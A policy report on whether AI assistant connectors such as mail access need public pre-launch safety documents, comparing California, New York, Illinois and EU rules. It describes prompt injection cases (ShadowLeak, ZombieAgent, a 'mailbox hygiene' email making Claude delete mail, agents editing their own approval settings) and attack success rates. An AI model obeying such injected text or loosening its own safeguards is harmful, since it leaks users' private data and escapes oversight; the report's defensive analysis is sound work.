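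After launch, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
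- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53's threshold for loss of control is one injury, much lower than its threshold for catastrophic risk. If a hijacked assistant harmed a patient by giving her false medical information, the developer might have to report it, but only if "loss of control" includes losing control to an attacker. SB 53 doesn't define the phrase. The theft of a million bank letters, with no injuries and losses below $1 billion, probably wouldn't meet either threshold.

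The public can't request these incident reports under California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give legislators and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As amended, it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53 and shares its definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The requirements for adding a connector to an existing model are therefore the same in both states.

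The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state, but it covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its safety tests.

New York's law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, and the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could try to use this power to require information about connectors, although developers could object that the law is about catastrophic risk.

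Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definitions and the same trigger for a transparency report. Its reporting clause has no start date of its own, so developers may have to publish reports in 2027, a year before they must have a framework.

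From 2028, large developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met the law's requirements for frameworks and reports. They must publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions. If a developer's framework doesn't cover connectors, the auditor has no particular reason to test them.

### The EU code looks beyond the model

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, and its powers include requesting information and recalling models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model that took more than $10^{25}$ operations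 to train is one of these.

Developers who sign must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks and examine sources of risk besides a model's capabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these sources include propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and affordances, which depend on how and where people use the model.

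Affordances and propensities are both relevant to connectors. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code, lists tool use, lack of oversight and "susceptibility to malicious actors" as affordances, and poor reliability as a propensity. METR's wording may not match the code exactly, but it suggests that a developer should examine both what an agent can reach and how easily outsiders can manipulate it.

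METR also describes loss of control in nearly the same words as OpenAI, so the uncertainty over whether the term includes hijacking probably comes from the EU code rather than from OpenAI.

Under the code, however, tool access and weak resistance to injection are sources of risk rather than risks themselves, and they matter if they make a systemic risk more likely or more serious. A developer could examine both and still conclude that a mail connector adds little to the danger of biological weapons or loss of control.

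Treating injection as a systemic risk in its own right would be harder. The experts who led the drafting say in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that the legal definition centers on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Prompt injection also works on older and weaker models, so it doesn't fit that definition well.

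The strongest argument on the other side comes from the principles at the start of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers models rather than finished AI systems, but assessments should still consider other software that a developer can reasonably expect the model to be built into. Signatories should also consider how quickly people are adopting the technology. An assessment that ignored hundreds of millions of possible connector users would therefore be incomplete, at least for a risk that grows with the number of users.

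The code also gives developers more reason than SB 53 does to reassess risk after launch. They must run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which they can define by user access or affordances, and repeat the full assessment if certain conditions arise. OpenAI's rule for updating assessments, described earlier, could cover a connector that materially increases risk, but probably not an ordinary mail connector.

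Developers report these assessments to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. METR's draft provides for public summaries only "as necessary".

The table compares the four sets of rules. The three American laws also share California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the European deadlines.

| Rules | In force | What triggers a new report or assessment | Deadline for reporting an incident |
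|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | The same | 72 hours |
| EU code | AI Act duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | A new model, or a material change in its systemic risks | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

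### European privacy law starts from the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. The duties it imposes depend on what happens to people's data, so adding a connector can trigger them even if the model stays the same.

Most of these duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For a consumer assistant, that is usually the developer. When an employer connects its staff's mailboxes, the employer is usually the controller and the developer handles data on its behalf. Both must secure the data to a level appropriate to the risk and test that security regularly.

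The GDPR comes closest to requiring a pre-launch safety document. If processing is likely to create a high risk for people, particularly because it uses new technology, the controller must complete a data protection impact assessment before the processing starts. The assessment must describe the processing, the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the controller must consult the privacy regulator before starting.

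A popular mail assistant would probably need an impact assessment because it reads private correspondence on a large scale, including messages from people who have never used the assistant or agreed to let it read their mail. A competent assessor should consider prompt injection because it is a well-known way to steal that data. But the GDPR doesn't mention the attack, set a maximum success rate for it, or require the controller to publish the assessment.

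The controller must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected without undue delay. These duties normally wouldn't apply when a researcher hijacks an assistant connected to her own test mailbox. Researchers can therefore find attacks like ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent, and developers can fix the flaws behind them, without anyone having to notify users.

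### How far do product-security rules reach?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include phone and desktop apps. It entered into force in December 2024. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027.

Manufacturers must now send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in a product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, but the final report is due within a month. A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated doesn't count as actively exploited, so on the known facts, none of the three Gmail demonstrations described earlier would have triggered this duty.

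The act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website, but it does cover remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that a product needs for one of its functions. The ChatGPT phone app can't read someone's mail without OpenAI's servers, so the part of the service behind that feature probably falls within the act. A flaw in that server code could therefore be reportable because OpenAI distributes an app.

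From December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks and release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. If that rule had applied in December 2025, OpenAI would have had to be sure it had fixed ZombieAgent before making connectors generally available. It is less clear how the rule applies to prompt injection in general. If a model's failure to separate data from instructions counts as an exploitable vulnerability, no current assistant that reads outside text could easily comply. Regulators may instead count only specific flaws as vulnerabilities, as the CVE Program does.

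Manufacturers will also have to disclose flaws publicly once they release a security update. That would reduce the current secrecy about fixes companies make on their own servers, but only after the product is on sale.

The AI Act has a separate cybersecurity rule that describes prompt injection quite well without naming it. Providers must make high-risk AI systems resilient against outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. The high-risk category includes certain uses in recruitment, education and credit scoring. A general email assistant wouldn't normally qualify, but one sold to screen job applications probably would.

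This rule isn't in force yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names indirect prompt injection as one of the ways AI security differs from ordinary software security, but the code is voluntary.

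### American consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including poor data security. If a developer promised that a connector was safe from hidden instructions when it wasn't, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. Even without a false promise, a practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

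OpenAI's Elevated Risk label could help the company defend against both kinds of claim, because people who have seen the warning can leave the feature off. The FTC could reply that a general warning doesn't help anyone recognise a hostile email. The FTC doesn't require developers to submit consumer software for approval before launch, so it would usually consider this argument only after a product was in use.

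Since January 2026, California has required businesses covered by its consumer privacy law to assess the risks before they begin processing sensitive personal information. This includes the contents of a person's email, unless the business is the intended recipient. A mail connector therefore probably needs a risk assessment, although a developer might argue for an exception if it doesn't use the mail to infer characteristics about the person. Regulators can ask for the assessment, but the business doesn't have to publish it.

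### One mail connector in two places

Suppose a large developer adds a mail connector to an existing frontier model on 10 December 2026 and offers it to consumers in California and the EU. The model's weights don't change. On 17 December, the developer learns that criminals have used hostile emails to copy messages from 10,000 users in each place. Nobody is physically injured, and the losses are far below $1 billion.

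| Stage | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI rules before launch | No new transparency report, unless the developer considers the model substantially modified | A new assessment only if the connector materially changes a systemic risk |
| Privacy rules before launch | Probably a risk assessment, which can stay private | Probably an impact assessment, which can stay private |
| AI incident report after the theft | None | Only if the theft counts as a serious incident under the code |
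| Notice to other authorities | The attorney general, if the developer has to notify more than 500 residents | A cybersecurity warning by 18 December if the act covers the product; a privacy notice by 20 December |
| Notice to users | By 16 January, if the letters contain the kinds of data on the state's list | Without undue delay, if the theft creates a high risk for them |

The Californian users might never hear about the theft, because the state's breach law covers only particular combinations of data, such as a name with a social security number or medical information. A name and home address, which Radware took in its ShadowLeak demonstration, wouldn't be enough. A bank letter that shows an account number but no access code or password might not qualify either. European users have broader protection because the GDPR covers any personal data and bases the duty to notify on the risk.

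The two places differ less before launch. In both, the developer would probably have to consider the danger and write down its conclusions, but customers would not be able to read them when deciding whether to connect a mailbox.

### The missing public document

Under American frontier laws and privacy laws, a developer can still launch a mail connector on an existing model without publishing any test results. The frontier laws require public reports, but only for new or modified models, and those reports concern catastrophic risk. Privacy laws require an assessment when a company begins a risky new use of personal data, but the company can keep the assessment private.

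A developer could voluntarily close part of this gap by treating access to private data as a substantial modification, or by adding connector tests to its framework. But the frontier laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that promised not to launch any connector above a stated attack success rate could therefore be penalized for breaking that promise, although it might argue that the law covers only the parts of a framework about catastrophic risk. This gives companies a reason to leave connectors out of their frameworks, since they would face no such penalty if they hadn't made the promise.

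## What would a pre-launch safety document for a connector contain?

A good document would cover which private data the connector reaches, what the agent can do with it, who might attack it and how testers tried to hijack it. It would also cover what risk remains and what would make the developer switch the connector off. Two launches in the summer of 2025 show how much of this developers have already published voluntarily.

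### Two precedents from 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The agent could browse the web, run code and read accounts such as Google Drive through connectors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes a section on prompt injection, which lists theft of data from a connector as one possible result. OpenAI warned that an attack could do more harm than in earlier products because the agent had more tools available at once.

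The table compares the agent's test results with those for Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, running on the o3 model.

| What the attack tried to do | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Distract the agent or steal data, text browser | 99.5% | No figure |
| Distract the agent, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Steal data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% |
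| Steal data that the agent had to fetch first, visual browser | 67% | 75% |

The attacks in the last row are closest to the mailbox attack, because the agent has to find the private data before it can leak it. These attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 25% for Operator. All four tests used a browser, so they didn't measure how the agent would handle hostile text from a connector.

The tests also measured the model alone, without the product's other safeguards. OpenAI added monitors, trained the agent to ask before sending an email, and turned off memory. The agent also paused if the user stopped watching while it was browsing a sensitive site such as webmail. OpenAI said it might revisit several of these protections later.

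OpenAI wrote much more about biological risk in the same system card. It treated the agent as High capability in biology as a precaution and published a summary of its internal Safeguards Report. The summary included a threat model, OpenAI's claims and test results for separate layers of protection. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that these safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI also hired outside testers for prompt injection, but published no comparable conclusion about whether its prompt injection safeguards were good enough.

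In August 2025, Anthropic opened a pilot of its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers and said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reported that in one internal test, an email about "mailbox hygiene" led Claude to delete the user's messages. Anthropic ran 123 test cases across 29 scenarios with the extension acting without approval. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Anthropic's new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%.

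Willison called 11.2% a "catastrophic failure rate". He also noted that Anthropic didn't recommend this mode and that the default settings gave users much more control, so the rate probably overstates the risk to a typical pilot user. The pilot's small size also limited the damage. If all 1,000 users had used the riskier mode and received one such attack each, about 112 attacks would have succeeded. If 120 million connected mailboxes, the number guessed earlier for ChatGPT, each received one attack, more than 13 million attacks would succeed at the same rate.

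Anthropic later opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers, partly because Claude had become harder to hijack. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack from the original pilot tests succeeded against the company's three newest models at general release. Those attacks were about a year old by then, so the result is better evidence of progress than of safety against new attacks.

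Anthropic based the number of people exposed at each stage on the evidence, which isn't possible with a system card published at full launch. However, it doesn't appear to have announced in advance what success rate would justify each stage.

### Three ways to bring injection into a framework

OpenAI could make prompt injection a Tracked Category with a threshold that can block a release, make it a Research Category, or require a document for each covered feature without setting a threshold. The table shows how each option would work. The entries for the two existing category types follow OpenAI's current rules, and the last column is a proposal.

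| | Tracked Category | Research Category | Duty to document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs off? | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Nobody signs off individual launches under the category | A named executive, such as the head of product security |
| What does OpenAI publish? | Test results and its reasons for releasing the model | Summaries of research, where feasible | The document, before users get the feature |
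| What happens if results worsen? | OpenAI must restore adequate safeguards before release | The group may recommend a change of policy | OpenAI publishes the worse result and can still launch |

Making prompt injection a Tracked Category would be the strictest option. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for better safeguards. It can't block a launch by withholding its opinion, because OpenAI's leadership can decide without one. If evidence emerges after launch that a safeguard isn't working, OpenAI promises to review whether its protections are still sufficient. But prompt injection probably doesn't meet the conditions for a Tracked Category, and the group would have little time to review hundreds of connectors.

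OpenAI lists a possible response for each Research Category, so a category could lead to safety requirements as well as research. For example, if a model can undermine its own safeguards and is also rated High or Critical in a Tracked Category, OpenAI would require its safety case to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI could write a similar response for prompt injection, requiring itself to show that a highly rated model's safeguards still work after an outsider hijacks a trusted user's agent. This would address the danger from agents with restricted cyber abilities, but it wouldn't cover a mail connector on an ordinary model.

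A documentation requirement would cover that mail connector. OpenAI could put the requirement in its governance framework or in a separate product policy. But publishing a bad result doesn't stop a launch. ChatGPT agent did worse than Operator on both visual tests of data theft, and OpenAI released it with those figures in the system card.

A developer can partly fix this by stating in the document what would make it withdraw the feature. The most sensible approach is therefore to require developers to document connectors and the conditions for withdrawing them, and to add a Research Category response for models rated High or Critical.

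### When would a developer have to write one?

A workable rule is that the developer must publish a document before giving an agent a new combination of three things:

- private data;
- text that outsiders can write;
- an action that can send data out or do damage that is hard to undo.

This follows Willison's lethal trifecta, except that the last condition also covers actions such as deleting files. A combination is new if no published document covers it.

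The developer has to consider everything else the user can switch on, as PromptArmor recommends companies do when they audit connectors. An uploaded file can bring in hostile text, and memory can carry private information into a later conversation. But the developer couldn't write a separate document for every pair of connectors, because ChatGPT had 1,933 connectors at the end of June 2026, which makes almost 1.9 million pairs. If the developer sorted them into, say, five kinds of private data, four kinds of outside text and four kinds of action, there would be 80 combinations, and one document could cover several of them.

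The document should treat removing a request for approval as adding an action. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison describes a pattern that Rehberger calls the "AI Kill Chain", in which an injection leads a confused deputy to use a tool that runs automatically. In some of the attacks Willison discusses, a coding agent also changed its own settings so that more dangerous tools could run without approval. A developer therefore shouldn't count a restriction as a safeguard if the agent can edit it.

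A read-only calendar connector gives an assistant access to private data, and an outsider can put text in the calendar by sending an invitation. The connector can't change or send anything, so an assistant with no other tools wouldn't need a safety document. If the assistant can also open web pages, it could put appointment details in a web address and send them to an attacker. The developer would then need a document, unless an earlier one already covered calendars combined with web access. ShadowLeak also combined access to private information with an ordinary web request.

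**A mail connector that can send messages** meets all three conditions by itself and needs a full document. If the developer launches it as read-only and adds sending six months later, they must update the document before users get the new feature.

The same rule applies to **a connector built by an outside company**, but the assistant's developer doesn't control all the software. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to use a second AI service. A user's private data might therefore reach a company she has never heard of.

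The outside company can also influence the agent directly. ChatGPT lets connectors add their own instructions to the model's context, and PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 283 were doing so by the end of June. One of them, Aleph, tells the agent to send feedback whenever a tool gives a poor result, and PromptArmor notes that this feedback could include sensitive data. An attacker who broke into a connector company's systems might be able to instruct many agents without sending any emails.

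The assistant's developer should publish the document in this case because it runs the model and the harness and decides which connectors to offer. The outside company would have to say what its tools do, where the data goes and when either changes.

### A document for an invented mail connector

Suppose a developer plans to offer a mail connector for its consumer assistant, starting with 10,000 users. The table is a shortened version of what it might publish. All the details and figures are invented.

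| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Product tested | The exact versions of the model, harness and connector, with the default settings |
| Data reached | Every message and attachment in the mailbox, including old mail. The assistant can't save any of it to memory |
| Outside text | Email and attachments from anyone |
| Actions allowed | Search, read and draft freely. Reply without approval to people the user has written to before. Ask before sending to anyone else. Move mail to a bin for 30 days, but never delete it permanently. No web access while the mailbox is connected |
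| Attackers considered | Strangers sending mass email, people who know the user, and criminals who have taken over a contact's account |
| Tests | 3,000 automated attempts across 300 scenarios, then four weeks of attacks by two outside teams who knew how the defences worked |
| Results | Private text reached the attacker in 6 of the 3,000 automated attempts, 4 of them in one scenario. The outside teams found no other way to get data out. The assistant completed 94% of ordinary tasks |
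| Remaining risk | All six leaks went to someone the user had written to before. The assistant may also repeat false statements from an email in its summaries |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Turn off the affected action if staff reproduce a leak and can't fix it within seven days. Stop adding users if leaks exceed 0.5% in any later test. Repeat the tests before changing the model |
| Sign-off | The head of product security, with the date and any objections from the testers |

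The explanation of where the leaks went is more informative than the overall leak rate of 0.2%, and easier to act on. Most people might accept the risk that someone they already know could steal their mail. A person with a violent former partner might not, and she could set the assistant to ask before every reply. The developer could also decide that replies sent without approval aren't worth the danger and remove them before launch.

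The section on allowed actions should describe only limits that software enforces. If the developer has only trained the model to ask before sending, the document should say so and report how often the model asks. ChatGPT agent's results are good for a trained behavior. In OpenAI's tests, it asked for confirmation before 91.0% of relevant actions, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

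The testers should send hostile text through the mailbox itself. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, attacks succeeded more often when they came through tools and outside content than when testers typed them into the chat. The document should report the results for each route separately.

Developers can reasonably keep some details private. OpenAI didn't publish the specific attacks its outside testers used on ChatGPT agent, to avoid giving attackers a guide. The invented document could likewise report that data leaked through replies without including the emails that caused the leak. An outside reviewer could check the private version.

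Standard headings would also make omissions easier to spot. Staufer and colleagues used the same headings for every product in their survey. Under "web conduct" in the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, they recorded finding nothing specific to the agent. A developer using the same headings for its own product would have to fill in that section or visibly leave it blank.

### Would it have caught ShadowLeak?

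A document like this would probably have revealed the route that ShadowLeak used, though testers might well have missed the attack itself.

Deep Research could read private mail, including emails from strangers, and it could open web addresses. An engineer listing its data and actions would have noticed, without having to devise a clever attack, that it could send mailbox contents to any website. Greshake and colleagues had warned about assistants that read email two years earlier. A cautious developer could have blocked live web access whenever Gmail was connected, though this would have made Deep Research less useful.

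Testing could also have shown that the danger was real. In July 2025, a month after Radware reported ShadowLeak, OpenAI published a 33% success rate for attacks meant to make ChatGPT agent fetch and leak private data. Those attacks targeted a different product and came through a browser, but OpenAI clearly had the methods to test for this kind of theft by then.

It is less certain that testers would have written an email that worked, since Radware's own first versions failed. An email that OpenAI later published, which appears to be from the same attack, posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed the assistant had "full authorization" to process employee profiles. OpenAI says filters don't usually catch attacks this well developed. Thinking of the email was the hard part, because at the 50% success rate mentioned earlier, ten independent tries with it would all have failed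 only about once in a thousand times.

The usual documents from that time wouldn't have helped much. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first it released under version 2 of its framework, describes tests of what the models did when system, developer and user messages conflicted. Those tests didn't include instructions in text the model retrieves, which is where ShadowLeak's were.

Other knowledge came only later. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for ways to hijack its browser agent. Such a tool might have found an email like Radware's, but it may not have been ready in time. In March 2026, OpenAI described Safe Url, which checks whether a web request would send information from the conversation to an outsider and, if so, asks the user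 or blocks the request. ZombieAgent later got around the ShadowLeak fix, so a document written between the two attacks might have wrongly described that fix as sufficient.

Even if the document had identified the route, OpenAI could have disclosed the risk and launched anyway. The conditions for withdrawal might have made more difference. If OpenAI's staff had reproduced ShadowLeak soon after the report, a seven-day limit like the one in the invented document would have cut off Deep Research's access to Gmail or the web for most of the seven weeks before the fix. The same limit would have kept the feature affected by ZombieAgent, which took 81 days to fix, off for about ten weeks.

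### Connectors change after launch

A pre-launch safety document can quickly become outdated. Antipov (2026) claims in the headline of *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту*, a July report on the Russian site SecurityLab, that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors changed their permissions within six weeks, but the original study, by PromptArmor, doesn't support this.

PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found that 931 of them, or 37%, had changed. Many of these changes, such as rewritten tool descriptions, did not involve permissions. The study counted 86 new permission scopes, which are specific rights that a connector requests. Even if each had belonged to a different connector, only about 3% of connectors would have gained one. The true share is probably lower, since Slack's connector alone went from one scope to 34.

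The 37% figure also has limitations. The two directories together listed only 1,442 connectors in early May, so the 2,517 probably include many that were added later and had less time to change. PromptArmor also sells a connector monitoring service, so it has a reason to stress how often connectors change.

Some of the changes were still important:

| What changed | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
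| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that accept different inputs | 664 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools to create, edit or delete content | 21 |
| Existing tools reclassified from read-only to able to write | 12 |

A count of permission scopes doesn't show everything a connector has gained. Dropbox's connector went from no scopes to eight, but it also went from eight tools to 24, and from no tools that OpenAI labels destructive to four. A mid-May document describing the connector as unable to destroy files would have been wrong by the end of June.

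PromptArmor counted a change every nine minutes on average, or about 160 a day, so developers couldn't realistically write a new document for each one. A narrower rule is more practical. Reclassified tools, new permission scopes and read-only connectors that gained writing tools add up to at most 119 cases in six weeks, or about three a day across both companies. Any connectors that could already write and gained their first destructive tools without new scopes would raise the total somewhat. Many of these cases would fit a combination that an existing document covers.

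When a change adds a new combination, the developer should keep the old version running until it has updated the document. ChatGPT already labels each action as read-only, writing or destructive, so OpenAI could detect many of these changes automatically. New wording in a tool's description can lead the agent to use the tool on untrusted text when it previously would not have, so rewritten descriptions also need a check, though a lighter one, such as repeating the automated attacks.

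Users also need to know about the changes. PromptArmor found that connectors rarely notified people or asked for their consent again. If the developer kept a dated list of changes with each document, someone who connected a read-only service in May could see that in June it became able to delete her files, and the assistant could ask her permission before using that ability.

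## What would the requirement cost, and would something else work better?

Writing a pre-launch safety document would take developers' time and staff, and attackers could learn something useful from it. Nobody seems to have measured these effects for connectors, so any estimate has to rely on rough arithmetic and studies of older disclosure requirements. Safe default permissions would protect users more directly than a document, but most other alternatives work better alongside a document than as a replacement for it.

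### Would it slow down releases?

The document for the hypothetical mail connector required outside teams to attack the connector for four weeks. That is a long wait for a company that updates its products every few weeks, and a rival might launch first. But testing can overlap with other work. ChatGPT's connectors were in beta for months, which would have left time for the tests before general release.

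A strict rule could also stop developers from learning through small releases. Anthropic (2026) told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, that lessons from its Claude for Chrome pilot shaped the safeguards it built before expanding access. If the rule had required a full document before the pilot, Anthropic would have written it without those lessons. A better rule would accept a short document covering the data, allowed actions and limits of a small pilot, and require the full version before a wider release.

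Anthropic also warns that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. A compulsory list of tests might do this, but a duty to publish results leaves the design open.

The requirement would burden small companies more than large ones, a point that *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) makes about security rules in general. If the two outside teams have three people each, four weeks of testing takes 24 person-weeks. OpenAI would hardly notice that much work, but it equals a month's work for all the engineers at a start-up that has six. Regulators could exempt some products, but the exemption should depend on how many people's data the agent can reach, not on how many users it has. An assistant that reads the files of ten hospitals, for example, has few customers but access to a great deal of private data.

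### Would it help attackers?

Disclosure could help attackers. If a developer reveals that its assistant replies to known contacts without approval, an attacker learns to start by taking over a contact's account. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) raised a similar concern about databases of methods for attacking and misusing AI, and advised the owners to strongly consider limiting public access.

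A safety document can leave out the attacks, as OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent did. Attackers can learn most of the document's other information by opening an account and experimenting, as Radware's researchers did. Ordinary users can't easily do the same, so secrecy withholds more information from them than from determined attackers.

Criminals might also use comparable scores to target the weakest product. But Gray Swan already publishes such scores, so a new requirement would add only a little to that risk.

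### Would anyone act on the document?

A developer could record a bad result and launch anyway, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. The result may have led OpenAI to add safeguards around the model, but outsiders can't tell.

Research on older assessment requirements suggests that an assessment changes decisions when people with enough knowledge and authority use it. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares the US Department of Homeland Security and the State Department, which had the same legal duty to assess the privacy effects of new technology and were both introducing radio chips in travel documents. Homeland Security took the duty much more seriously, partly because it had privacy experts with standing inside the organisation.

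Publicity also seems to change behaviour. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure of a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) estimated that American laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%, a modest benefit.

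These studies are only a rough guide to connectors. None of them concerns AI, and both studies of publicity looked at disclosure after a product was in use or after a breach. Companies could patch the flaws in Arora's study, whereas no patch makes a language model reliably separate data from instructions. To be useful, a document about that weakness has to affect other decisions, such as whether the assistant may send mail without asking or how many people get the feature. It would be more likely to do so if it named an executive who must sign it and stated in advance what would make the company withdraw the feature.

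Business customers could add pressure on developers. OCC (2026), guidance from a US banking regulator, gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including their outside suppliers, testing and documentation. A bank that expects questions from an examiner has good reason to read a developer's test results and to be wary of a supplier that has none.

### Would honest developers look worse?

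Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that candour can make a developer look less safe but can also earn it credit. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 was 244 pages long and reported injection results for four kinds of use. VentureBeat opened its comparison of four developers by saying that Anthropic had published the highest injection figures that spring, including the 31.5% rate for the browser without safeguards. A reader who stopped there might have concluded that Claude was the least safe choice.

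The rest of the article reached the opposite judgement. It treated Anthropic's figures as the only solid evidence in the comparison and credited the company with admitting that its coding results were worse than the previous model's. It also advised buyers to treat a product as untested if the supplier had published no rate for the way they planned to use it. If buyers follow that advice, publishing no rate hurts a developer more than publishing a mediocre one.

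Other coverage has been mixed. Willison called the 11.2% attack success rate in Anthropic's browser pilot catastrophic, while The Decoder later ran headlines praising Claude's resistance to attacks. The criticism didn't stop Anthropic from publishing, but other developers may have seen the same coverage and decided to publish less. The coverage also doesn't show whether Anthropic gained or lost customers.

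A disclosure rule for every developer would remove much of the disadvantage, because rivals would have to disclose too. They could still choose an easy test, though. Anthropic told NIST that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving, and argued that comparable evaluations would encourage developers to compete on security. A disclosure rule would therefore work much better with a common test.

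### The case for keeping the frameworks narrow

A frontier safety framework is valuable because it can stop a release. For that to work, company leaders have to take the requirement for "adequate safeguards" literally, even when a launch is worth billions of dollars. Covering prompt injection would make this harder because no developer can currently prevent it completely. Leaders would have to block nearly every useful agent or keep approving safeguards that they know will sometimes fail. After a year of accepting small leaks under the framework, they might find it easier to accept a gap in the safeguards against biological weapons.

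The extra reviews would also take time from the people who judge those safeguards. By PromptArmor's figures, connectors for Claude and ChatGPT had up to about three changes a day that might need a new assessment. If half were ChatGPT's and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group spent 30 minutes on each, the reviews would take about five hours a week from a group that has also had to deal with OpenAI's models breaking into other companies' systems. A mistake about a mail connector could expose many people's emails, but OpenAI can switch the connector off, whereas a mistake about a model that helps someone make a pathogen could kill thousands of people and couldn't be undone.

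The known harm doesn't yet justify the time this requirement would take. There are no confirmed victims of connector attacks on ChatGPT, and Anthropic told NIST in March 2026 that most attackers could still make more money from phishing or ransomware than from targeting agents. Security teams can also change a permission or block an attack route much faster than a committee can revise a framework. If developers risk legal penalties for breaking promises in their frameworks, adding a risk that changes every week might lead their lawyers to weaken the promises about other risks.

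Three US agencies have drawn a similar boundary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out voluntary measures for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. In a footnote, the agencies explain that they don't treat an injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because an agent following an injected instruction is acting on instructions. The distinction is useful in practice because investigators need to examine the model when an agent breaks its limits by itself, but after an injection they also need to find the attacker and the hostile text.

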